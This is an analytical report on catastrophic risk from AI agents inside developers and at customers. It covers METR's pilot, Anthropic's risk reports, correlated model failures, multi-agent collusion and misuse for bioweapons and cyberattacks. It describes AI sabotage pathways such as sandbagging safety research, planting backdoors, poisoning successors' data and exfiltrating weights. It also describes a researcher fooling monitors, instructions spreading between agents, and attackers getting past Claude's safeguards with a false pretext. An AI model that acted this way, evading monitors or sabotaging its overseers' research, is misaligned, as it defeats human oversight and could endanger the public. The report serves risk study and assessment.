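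The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. Unlike a model, though, the researcher could plan in private. If the monitors had covered the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

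METR judged that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

An agent could start a small rogue deployment, as METR defines it, without having a lasting aim. For example, it might run unauthorised copies of itself to finish a job. Corrupting a successor without anyone noticing is harder because it takes stealth and an understanding of opponents, which these agents lacked. METR's findings therefore give some reason to think that staff would have caught such an attempt in early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about whether any agent has a lasting misaligned aim.

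### The terms on which the companies took part

Any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so outsiders can't tell whether any did. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may not be typical. They don't include xAI or any of the Chinese developers.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR disclosed redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the public report omits some supporting details without saying so. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. In return, it got more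 access than in earlier projects, and no company had the right to approve the public report. METR stands by its conclusions, but outsiders have to trust its judgement about what was safe to omit.

The findings also describe the agents of early 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask whether copies of the agent colluded, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether its motives came from particular parts of its training. The answers would help establish whether agents have lasting aims, a question the 44 incidents mostly leave open.

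METR tentatively planned to repeat the whole exercise in late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a repeat yet. Its November study of research speed is a separate project that covers only Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

### Anthropic's eight routes to sabotage

Anthropic's assessments cover more ways an internal agent could do lasting damage than rogue deployment alone. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first assessment in October, as a pilot for obligations that the company expected to take on later. That assessment listed nine pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists eight.

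| What the model would do | Where it would be working |
|---|---|
| Hold back effort across a wide range of safety research | Inside Anthropic |
| Sabotage particular pieces of safety research | Inside Anthropic |
| Plant backdoors in code to help later misaligned models | Inside Anthropic |
| Poison the training data of later models | Inside Anthropic |
| Copy its own weights to outside machines and operate there | Inside Anthropic |
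| Keep a rogue deployment running on the company's systems | Inside Anthropic |
| Sabotage research at other well-resourced AI developers | At a customer |
| Sabotage decisions in major governments | At a government |

The first four rows are ways of influencing a successor, much as in the argument about Agent-4. The seventh is external deployment by definition, but it endangers another company's internal research. The list includes careless corruption as well as scheming, because Anthropic allows that a model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

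Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. It would consider such sabotage very unlikely in an organisation where models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what the models did, but highly plausible in one where models routinely ran major technical projects with as little supervision as senior staff.

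Six of the eight pathways involve Anthropic's own use of its models, but that count doesn't measure how much of the risk is internal, because one pathway could carry more risk than all the others together. The definition of sabotage also focuses on models with powerful access inside an important organisation. None of the eight pathways covers thousands of ordinary customers' agents failing together, so the list is no evidence that such a failure would be less dangerous.

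### Why Anthropic considers the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 gives the most detailed account of the company's reasoning. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. Its main claim is that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to evaluate and control them.

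Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. If a model can't hide its bad behaviour, months of use without detected sabotage are evidence that little sabotage took place. METR's finding that agents were weak at stealth gives the claim some independent support, although it concerns models from several months earlier.

Anthropic has already seen some misalignment in its models, but it considers the expected harm low because the models seemed to be trying to do well at their assigned tasks. It considers it very unlikely that its models have unknown, severe misalignment in almost all contexts. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to rule out because tests may never produce those contexts, but Anthropic also judges the expected harm from this kind to be low.

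Anthropic also assesses whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. It thinks they probably would for all the pathways that involve internal use, provided the misalignment is of a known kind or limited to certain contexts. For most of these pathways, it reasons that a model would have to make many attempts, many of them visible to monitors, and that the monitors would catch at least one and staff would then respond. This argument is weaker if a monitor consistently misses the same kind of behavior. If a model were misaligned in almost all contexts and nobody knew, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe.

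Anthropic names the main ways it could be wrong. Its models may be better at concealment than it believes, or may suddenly become better at it as they grow. They may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

One way to test such reasoning is to create a misaligned model on purpose and see whether the company's checks would catch it. Anthropic has used deliberately adversarial training to produce models that misbehave across many situations. It reports that the misbehaviour was not subtle and would be easy to detect, and it doubts that ordinary training would produce anything so severe. It concludes only that hidden, severe and widespread misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and the Hugging Face incident made it less confident. This caution seems right, because catching openly misbehaving models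 shows only that the audits work on models of that kind. A model that had developed its own aims during training, and had reason to hide them, could be much harder to find.

### How the verdict has changed

Bowman and colleagues judged the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

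In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people trust it with more dangerous work. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 at first gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June the company corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document.

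In August Anthropic raised its risk estimate to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change shows that the estimate rose, but not by how much. The new estimate also covers only the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. By October the company had finished training two more unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express.

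### Where METR agreed and where it found the evidence thin

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while doubting some of the arguments for them. In its review of the October 2025 pilot, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. It recommended further tests, filtering of training data and better tracking of incidents.

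When METR reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also endorsed the "very low but not negligible" assessment, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was therefore using external deployment as evidence that a model was safe to use internally. No such evidence can exist for a model that stays inside the company, so assessors have to judge Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, without it.

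In April 2026 Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview to clarify that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

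The other part concerned the danger that automating AI research might speed up progress too much for people to manage. METR had extensive non-public data for this part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. The main disagreement was about how close the models were to the company's early warning threshold, which METR considered it plausible they had already crossed.

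### What these assessments can say about external agents

In August, Anthropic judged that misalignment was less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use, because it expected external use to be smaller in volume and more conservative. But if such misalignment did arise in external use, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. It was more confident in its safeguards on internal use.

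This supports the view that internal deployment is the more dangerous setting, but the company can't watch external deployment as closely. In February Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how other organisations used its models, although it expected substantial use by governments and major technology companies, including some rival developers. The company's comparison also leaves out people who misuse a model that is working as intended.

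The ranking changes when misuse is included. Of the four kinds of catastrophic risk that Anthropic rated in February, it gave the highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", to novel chemical and biological weapons. Moderately well-resourced groups, which would mostly be outside the company, could use the models to build them. Anthropic rated sabotage "very low but not negligible" and automated research "very low". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment to "low" as well, so the February ranking may no longer hold.

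Outside assessors tend to ask different questions about external risks than about internal agents. The UK's AI Security Institute tests what models can do and how well their safeguards resist attack. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused Claude, and Anthropic tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Neither examines whether agents working for customers have the means, motive and opportunity to act against the people they serve.

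A study of external agents as deep as METR's study of internal ones would be much harder. Four companies could give METR their best models, their monitoring records and an account of how their staff used AI. The equivalent evidence about external agents is spread across thousands of customers, each with its own permissions and its own monitoring, if any. The developer may never learn what an agent did on a customer's machines. The shortage of documented failures among customers' agents is therefore weak evidence that they are safer than internal agents.

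## How large numbers of customers' agents could cause a catastrophe

Customers' agents usually have less access than a developer's own, so the argument that external deployment is the main source of risk depends on how many of these agents there are. When a developer releases a model, thousands of organisations may use copies of it in hospitals, banks, warehouses and government offices. Even if no single agent had much power, they could cause a catastrophe if enough of them went wrong together, or if institutions came to depend on them so heavily that people could no longer take the work back.

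Large numbers of customers' agents could cause a catastrophe in three main ways. Agents that run on the same model may share a fault and fail together when something triggers it. Agents that each behave acceptably alone may cause harm when they interact. And people may slowly lose influence over institutions that no longer need their labour, even if every agent does what its owner asks.

### What a shared fault does to the odds

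When one shared fault makes many systems fail at the same time, engineers call it a common-cause failure. To see why this matters, suppose customers run a million agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously on a given day. If the agents fail independently, an average of one fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Society could treat such failures much as it treats car accidents.

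Now suppose that all the agents share one fault, and that the chance of them all meeting its trigger on a given day is also one in a million. Each agent is as reliable as before, but any failure now involves all of them at once.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Share of days with no failure | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that all the agents fail on one day within ten years | Effectively zero | About 1 in 270 |
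| Likely number of failures in the first 1,000 days | About 1,000 | None |

The last row shows why a good record can mislead. If agents failed independently, a developer would have seen about a thousand failures after 1,000 days and could have learned from them. With the shared fault, it would almost certainly have seen no failures in a billion agent-days, and might conclude that its agents were extremely safe. Weeks of public use without a major incident partly reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6. Such use is likely to expose common, independent failures but unlikely to expose a rare trigger that affects every copy.

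A real model could also contain many faults. If it had 100 unrelated faults, each with its own one-in-a-million trigger, the chance of at least one mass failure within ten years would rise to about 31 per cent. A real trigger would seldom affect every agent, though, because customers give their agents different instructions and tools, and a model can respond differently to the same input each time. But a trigger that affected only 1 per cent of the agents would still cause 10,000 to fail together.

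Spreading the agents across ten models with unrelated faults would make mass failures ten times as frequent and a tenth as large. That would help if damage grows faster than the number of agents that fail at once. For example, a hospital might cope with a small outage by sending patients to nearby hospitals, but not if the outage had hit those hospitals too.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

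On 19 July 2024, computers around the world crashed because of a shared fault. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for monitoring customers' computers for attacks. The fault dated from February, when the company added a template for detecting a new kind of attack. The template defined 21 input fields, but the surrounding code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests missed the mismatch partly because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to look for one. Four updates in March and April also accepted any value there, so they worked. The July update was the first to require a particular value, and Windows computers that received it crashed when they tried to read a value that did not exist.

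CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the broad impact to Falcon's use by many businesses that ran critical services. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to detect disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly affected patient care, including fetal monitoring and viewing medical images. The researchers could not tell from the scans how far staff had worked around the problem.

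The incident closely resembles the invented example. A fault went undetected through testing and months of normal operation, and the trigger then reached millions of machines within about an hour. CrowdStrike already released full versions of its software in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not extend these precautions to the smaller, more frequent updates that carried the trigger until after the incident.

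A fault shared by many AI agents could be worse than the Falcon failure in some ways and less serious in others. A crashed computer stops working and its owner notices, whereas a faulty agent might carry on approving payments or changing prescriptions with output that looked normal, so the harm could be greater and take longer to discover. If the fault were a misaligned aim, the agents might also resist correction. But agents vary more in what they do than Falcon's code, which was identical on every machine and failed in the same way each time. Recovery might be easier too. Staff had to repair the crashed machines by hand, one at a time, while a developer that hosts its own model could move every customer back to an older version at once. This would stop further harm but would not reverse what the agents had already done.

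The CrowdStrike outage was not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or lasting loss of control. Tully and colleagues found that most of the hospital services they tracked recovered within six hours, and about 99 per cent of the Falcon installations on Windows were back online ten days later. The outage is good evidence that a shared fault can pass through testing and reach a large part of a country's critical services, but much weaker evidence about whether such a fault in AI agents would kill a great many people.

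### Whether models from different developers fail alike

Using models from several developers helps protect customers only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and measured how often each pair of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, they agreed 60 per cent of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, the models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

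Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Customers have the most reason to choose the most accurate models, which may therefore protect them least against a shared error.

This matters for safeguards that use one model to check another. Suppose a hospital asks two models the same question and refers any disagreement to a doctor. Of 100 questions that both models get wrong, the doctor would see about 67 if the models picked their wrong answers at random, but only 40 at the rate of agreement that Kim and colleagues found. They also found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake.

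A simulated job market shows the effect of such similarities. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. Firms as a group still hired best when they used the newest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A customer may therefore have little reason to choose a less accurate model just to be different, even if more variety would make everyone safer from mass failures.

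These results do not show that agents would take the same dangerous action on the same day. Two models may give the same wrong answer because it is nearly right or because the question is hard, rather than because they share a flaw. The newest models in the job-market simulation also date from 2024. Still, the study makes it unsafe to assume that different developers' models have unrelated faults.

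### Agents that are safe alone and harmful together

Agents can also cause harm without sharing a fault. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete, as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

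Hammond and colleagues also identify seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- information that some agents have and others lack
- effects that spread through networks
- competition that favours harmful traits
- unstable feedback between agents
- difficulty in making credible promises
- goals or abilities that appear only in a group
- new kinds of security weakness

In one experiment, the researchers trained one model to move right for an emergency vehicle, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in only two. Each rule was sensible on its own, and testing either trained model among drivers who shared its convention would probably not have revealed the problem.

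A common standard could prevent that failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that miscoordination can generally be addressed with technical remedies such as shared protocols, while conflict and collusion are harder to remove because they can serve each agent's own objective. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, but warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse.

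Speed adds to the danger. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. According to later research summarised by Hammond and colleagues, these algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. A pause in trading gave people time to respond. Agents that deal with each other across thousands of businesses might have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause them.

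Interaction can also make a shared fault more dangerous, because agents may pass the trigger to one another. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, 20 steps would reach a million. The image was a deliberate attack, but an accidental trigger in a document that agents kept forwarding could spread in the same way.

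More recent work supports the view that tests of single agents are not enough. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that such tests cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents. A second paper with the main title *Institutional AI* (2026), on collusion in simulated markets, cites research in which agents that each comply with their rules may still collude, including agents that oversee others. If so, adding AI monitors would not necessarily make a large system safer.

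None of these experiments comes close to a catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose small-scale examples, and their driving experiment used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026 standards. The evidence shows that harmful interactions occur and that ordinary testing can miss them. Researchers know much less about how severe such interactions would be among capable agents that run hospitals or power grids.

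### How people could lose control without a sudden takeover

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways widespread use of AI could end in disaster. In the first, AI becomes much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they care about. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company might use it to raise profits by manipulating customers. People would correct some of these problems by improving the measures, but as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do this too. Human reasoning would gradually lose its power to steer society. Many people would be getting richer during this process, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

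In Christiano's other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as this helps them gain influence. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts society, a few automated systems fail, and their failures disturb others. Once people can no longer recover from a general breakdown, the influence-seeking systems have little reason to keep cooperating.

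This resembles a common-cause failure because the same crisis changes all the systems' incentives at once, but the systems need not share a model or a programming error. Buying from several developers would therefore offer limited protection. The scenario does require many systems to have lasting misaligned aims, which is also the least supported premise in the argument about corrupted successors.

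Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) do not rely on that premise in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI replaced most human labour, most income would no longer go to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, competition between the owners would still reduce people's influence.

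Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this outcome. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but lose their say over where the economy is going. This would count as a catastrophe if the loss of control were permanent. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in mass death.

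The argument is coherent, but it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the process was not yet visible in that figure when they wrote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who saw their wages collapse might tax AI, restrict it or demand a share of its ownership long before they lost the ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic changes would weaken voters' power to act, and that countries or firms that held back would fall behind. Which of these happens depends partly on how quickly AI replaces labour.

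In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first emerge from a "patchwork" of less general agents. They define AGI as a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. Most safety work assumes that one company will build it as a single model. In a patchwork, several agents might write a financial report together: one would divide up the work, another find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. Businesses have an economic reason to work this way, because cheap specialised agents are good enough for most tasks.

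On this account, the most capable system in the world might be one that no developer had built or tested as a whole. It might emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, or suddenly, when somebody introduced a better program for dividing tasks among agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They also suggest keeping agent markets separate from the open internet and critical infrastructure, and having humans check agents' decisions before they take effect. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), describes the opposite as the default, in which agent markets arise unplanned and connect openly to the human economy.

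Many agents may be copies of one base model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies can also all fail for the same reason. The layers of protection they propose work best if the layers fail for different reasons, and the results of Kim and colleagues give reason to doubt that they will where AI models do the monitoring. The hypothesis also applies to internal deployment, because a company that ran thousands of specialised agents on its own research could assemble a patchwork.

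The three positions therefore call for different remedies. Reliably aligning individual systems would prevent the sudden breakdown Christiano describes, because no system would seek influence. It would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Tomašev and colleagues would combine it with rules for how agents deal with one another.

### Objections to the case

A small share of customers' agents with important permissions may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Critics can point out that customers' agents have narrow permissions, and that an agent that answers emails cannot shut down a water plant, however many copies of it fail. This is a good reason not to count all agents as equally dangerous. But if one in a thousand of the million agents controlled critical equipment, a shared fault could cause 1,000 critical failures in a day. If the agents failed independently, there would be about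 one critical failure every 1,000 days. The CrowdStrike outage also shows that a fault in a product on less than 1 per cent of machines can affect a third of the hospitals in a sample. Permissions may also widen, since firms that closely supervise their agents may lose business to firms that don't.

The objection is stronger for the newest models, since Anthropic expects customers to use them less, and more cautiously, than it does itself. Customers' agents may therefore outnumber Anthropic's mainly among older, less capable models, which are less likely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

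A further objection is that failures outside the company are visible, so people can stop them. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes. Visibility is a substantial protection against obvious failures of models that a developer hosts, and it would be missing if the flaw were hidden in internal research. The protection is weaker if the agents fail quietly, if they have already done irreversible things, or if customers run their own copies of the model. Withdrawing a model is also harder if people can't manage without the agents for a while. In 2024, hospitals still had staff who could fall back on manual procedures, and an institution that had replaced such staff would find it harder to stop using its agents.

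Visibility protects least against gradual disempowerment, because there may be no failure to see. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no single defining event. It says much of the prevention must happen outside the developer, in how society adopts AI and provides for people whose work AI replaces. A developer could not achieve this by recalling a model.

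Finally, defenders of the internal view can argue that a shared fault originates inside the developer, and that customers only suffer the consequences. This assumes that a risk "arises" where the fault originates. The CrowdStrike outage was clearly external if a risk arises where the harm occurs. If it arises where prevention would work best, the outage supports action in both places, because a check inside the company could have caught the missing field, and a staged release to customers could have limited the damage even if nobody had caught it.

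Even on the origin reading, the objection holds only if an AI system working inside the company introduced the fault, so a human error like the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values would not count. Faults introduced by AI will become more common as agents write more of developers' code, so the objection may grow stronger. But it applies only to shared faults. In the driving experiment, the danger came from putting two conventions on the same road, and gradual disempowerment could happen with models that have no fault.

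## Deliberate misuse by customers, insiders and thieves

People can also deliberately cause a catastrophe with a model that works as its developer intended. Releasing a model gives its capabilities to many more people, most of whom the developer doesn't know, while internal use gives a few people a stronger model with fewer restrictions.

Suppose that one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass murder. A product with ten million users would have ten such users, while a company with 2,000 staff would have, on average, 0.002 such employees. Even if safeguards stopped nine of the ten users, there would be 500 times as many attempts outside the company as inside. Internal misuse would then be the greater danger only if each insider's attempt did more than 500 times as much expected harm as a customer's. A difference that large is hard to believe for making a known pathogen, which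 a customer might do about as well as an employee, but it is more plausible for seizing control of a country, which hardly any customer could attempt.

### Customers and biological weapons

A model might help an untrained person make a known pathogen, or help skilled scientists design a worse one. Anthropic assesses these two dangers separately in its risk reporting. The first matters because a model could help the many people who lack the skills today. The second involves far fewer people, but they already have laboratories and training.

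The best public experiment on untrained people is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

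Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 2.6 times as likely.

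The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so even the successful participants did not show that they could complete a real project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

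Hong and colleagues describe much of laboratory skill as tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn such work alone, although making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses. The trial measured average beginners, but one exceptional person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

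Anthropic has revised its judgements about its models as they have become more capable. When it released Claude Opus 4, it introduced its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections because the model had done better on its tests. It called this a precaution, and the limits on use covered only certain tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic now considers that Opus 4 and the later Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Participants in the trial used Opus 4, so the trial's modest result fits that view. But Anthropic reports that its newer models can handle far more complex science, and it has restricted a wider range of biological questions in response.

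In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which users, all working scientists, pursued research that could have supported biological weapons. The company could not establish that any of them intended harm. It had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

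In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the user had reached Claude through an intermediary that sent rejected requests on to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. In another case, filters kept a bird flu researcher away from the most capable models, and the researcher continued with weaker ones. The safeguards reduced the help these users got from Claude but did not stop their work.

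### Customers and cyberattacks

Attackers have already used released models on a large scale. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that the group got round Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts.

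Within a year, far less powerful attackers were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted this method, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of it. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had agents test whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild any that was detected. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all of the misuse relied on models older and weaker than Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos.

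These were cases of spying, theft and extortion, a long way from mass death. A more capable model might find flaws in the systems that run hospitals or power grids. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity describes a model of roughly this strength. A model meets it in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
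- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that it does. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

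OpenAI responded by giving different customers different levels of access. The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber work, and accounts that seem risky face tighter limits. A small group of testers got the advanced capabilities first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the monitoring can also stop honest customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

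Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to get round its refusals, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and looks for patterns across conversations, so a real attacker should succeed less often, but safeguards on a model with millions of customers have to stop even the most persistent of them.

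### Open-weight models and copying

A developer's safeguards cover only its own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't watch them or close their account. Users can also alter the weights to remove the model's refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

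If an open-weight model can do what an attacker needs, withholding a stronger model doesn't prevent the attack. Withholding it still helps prevent harms that only the stronger model makes possible, until open-weight models catch up. The Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at particular tasks.

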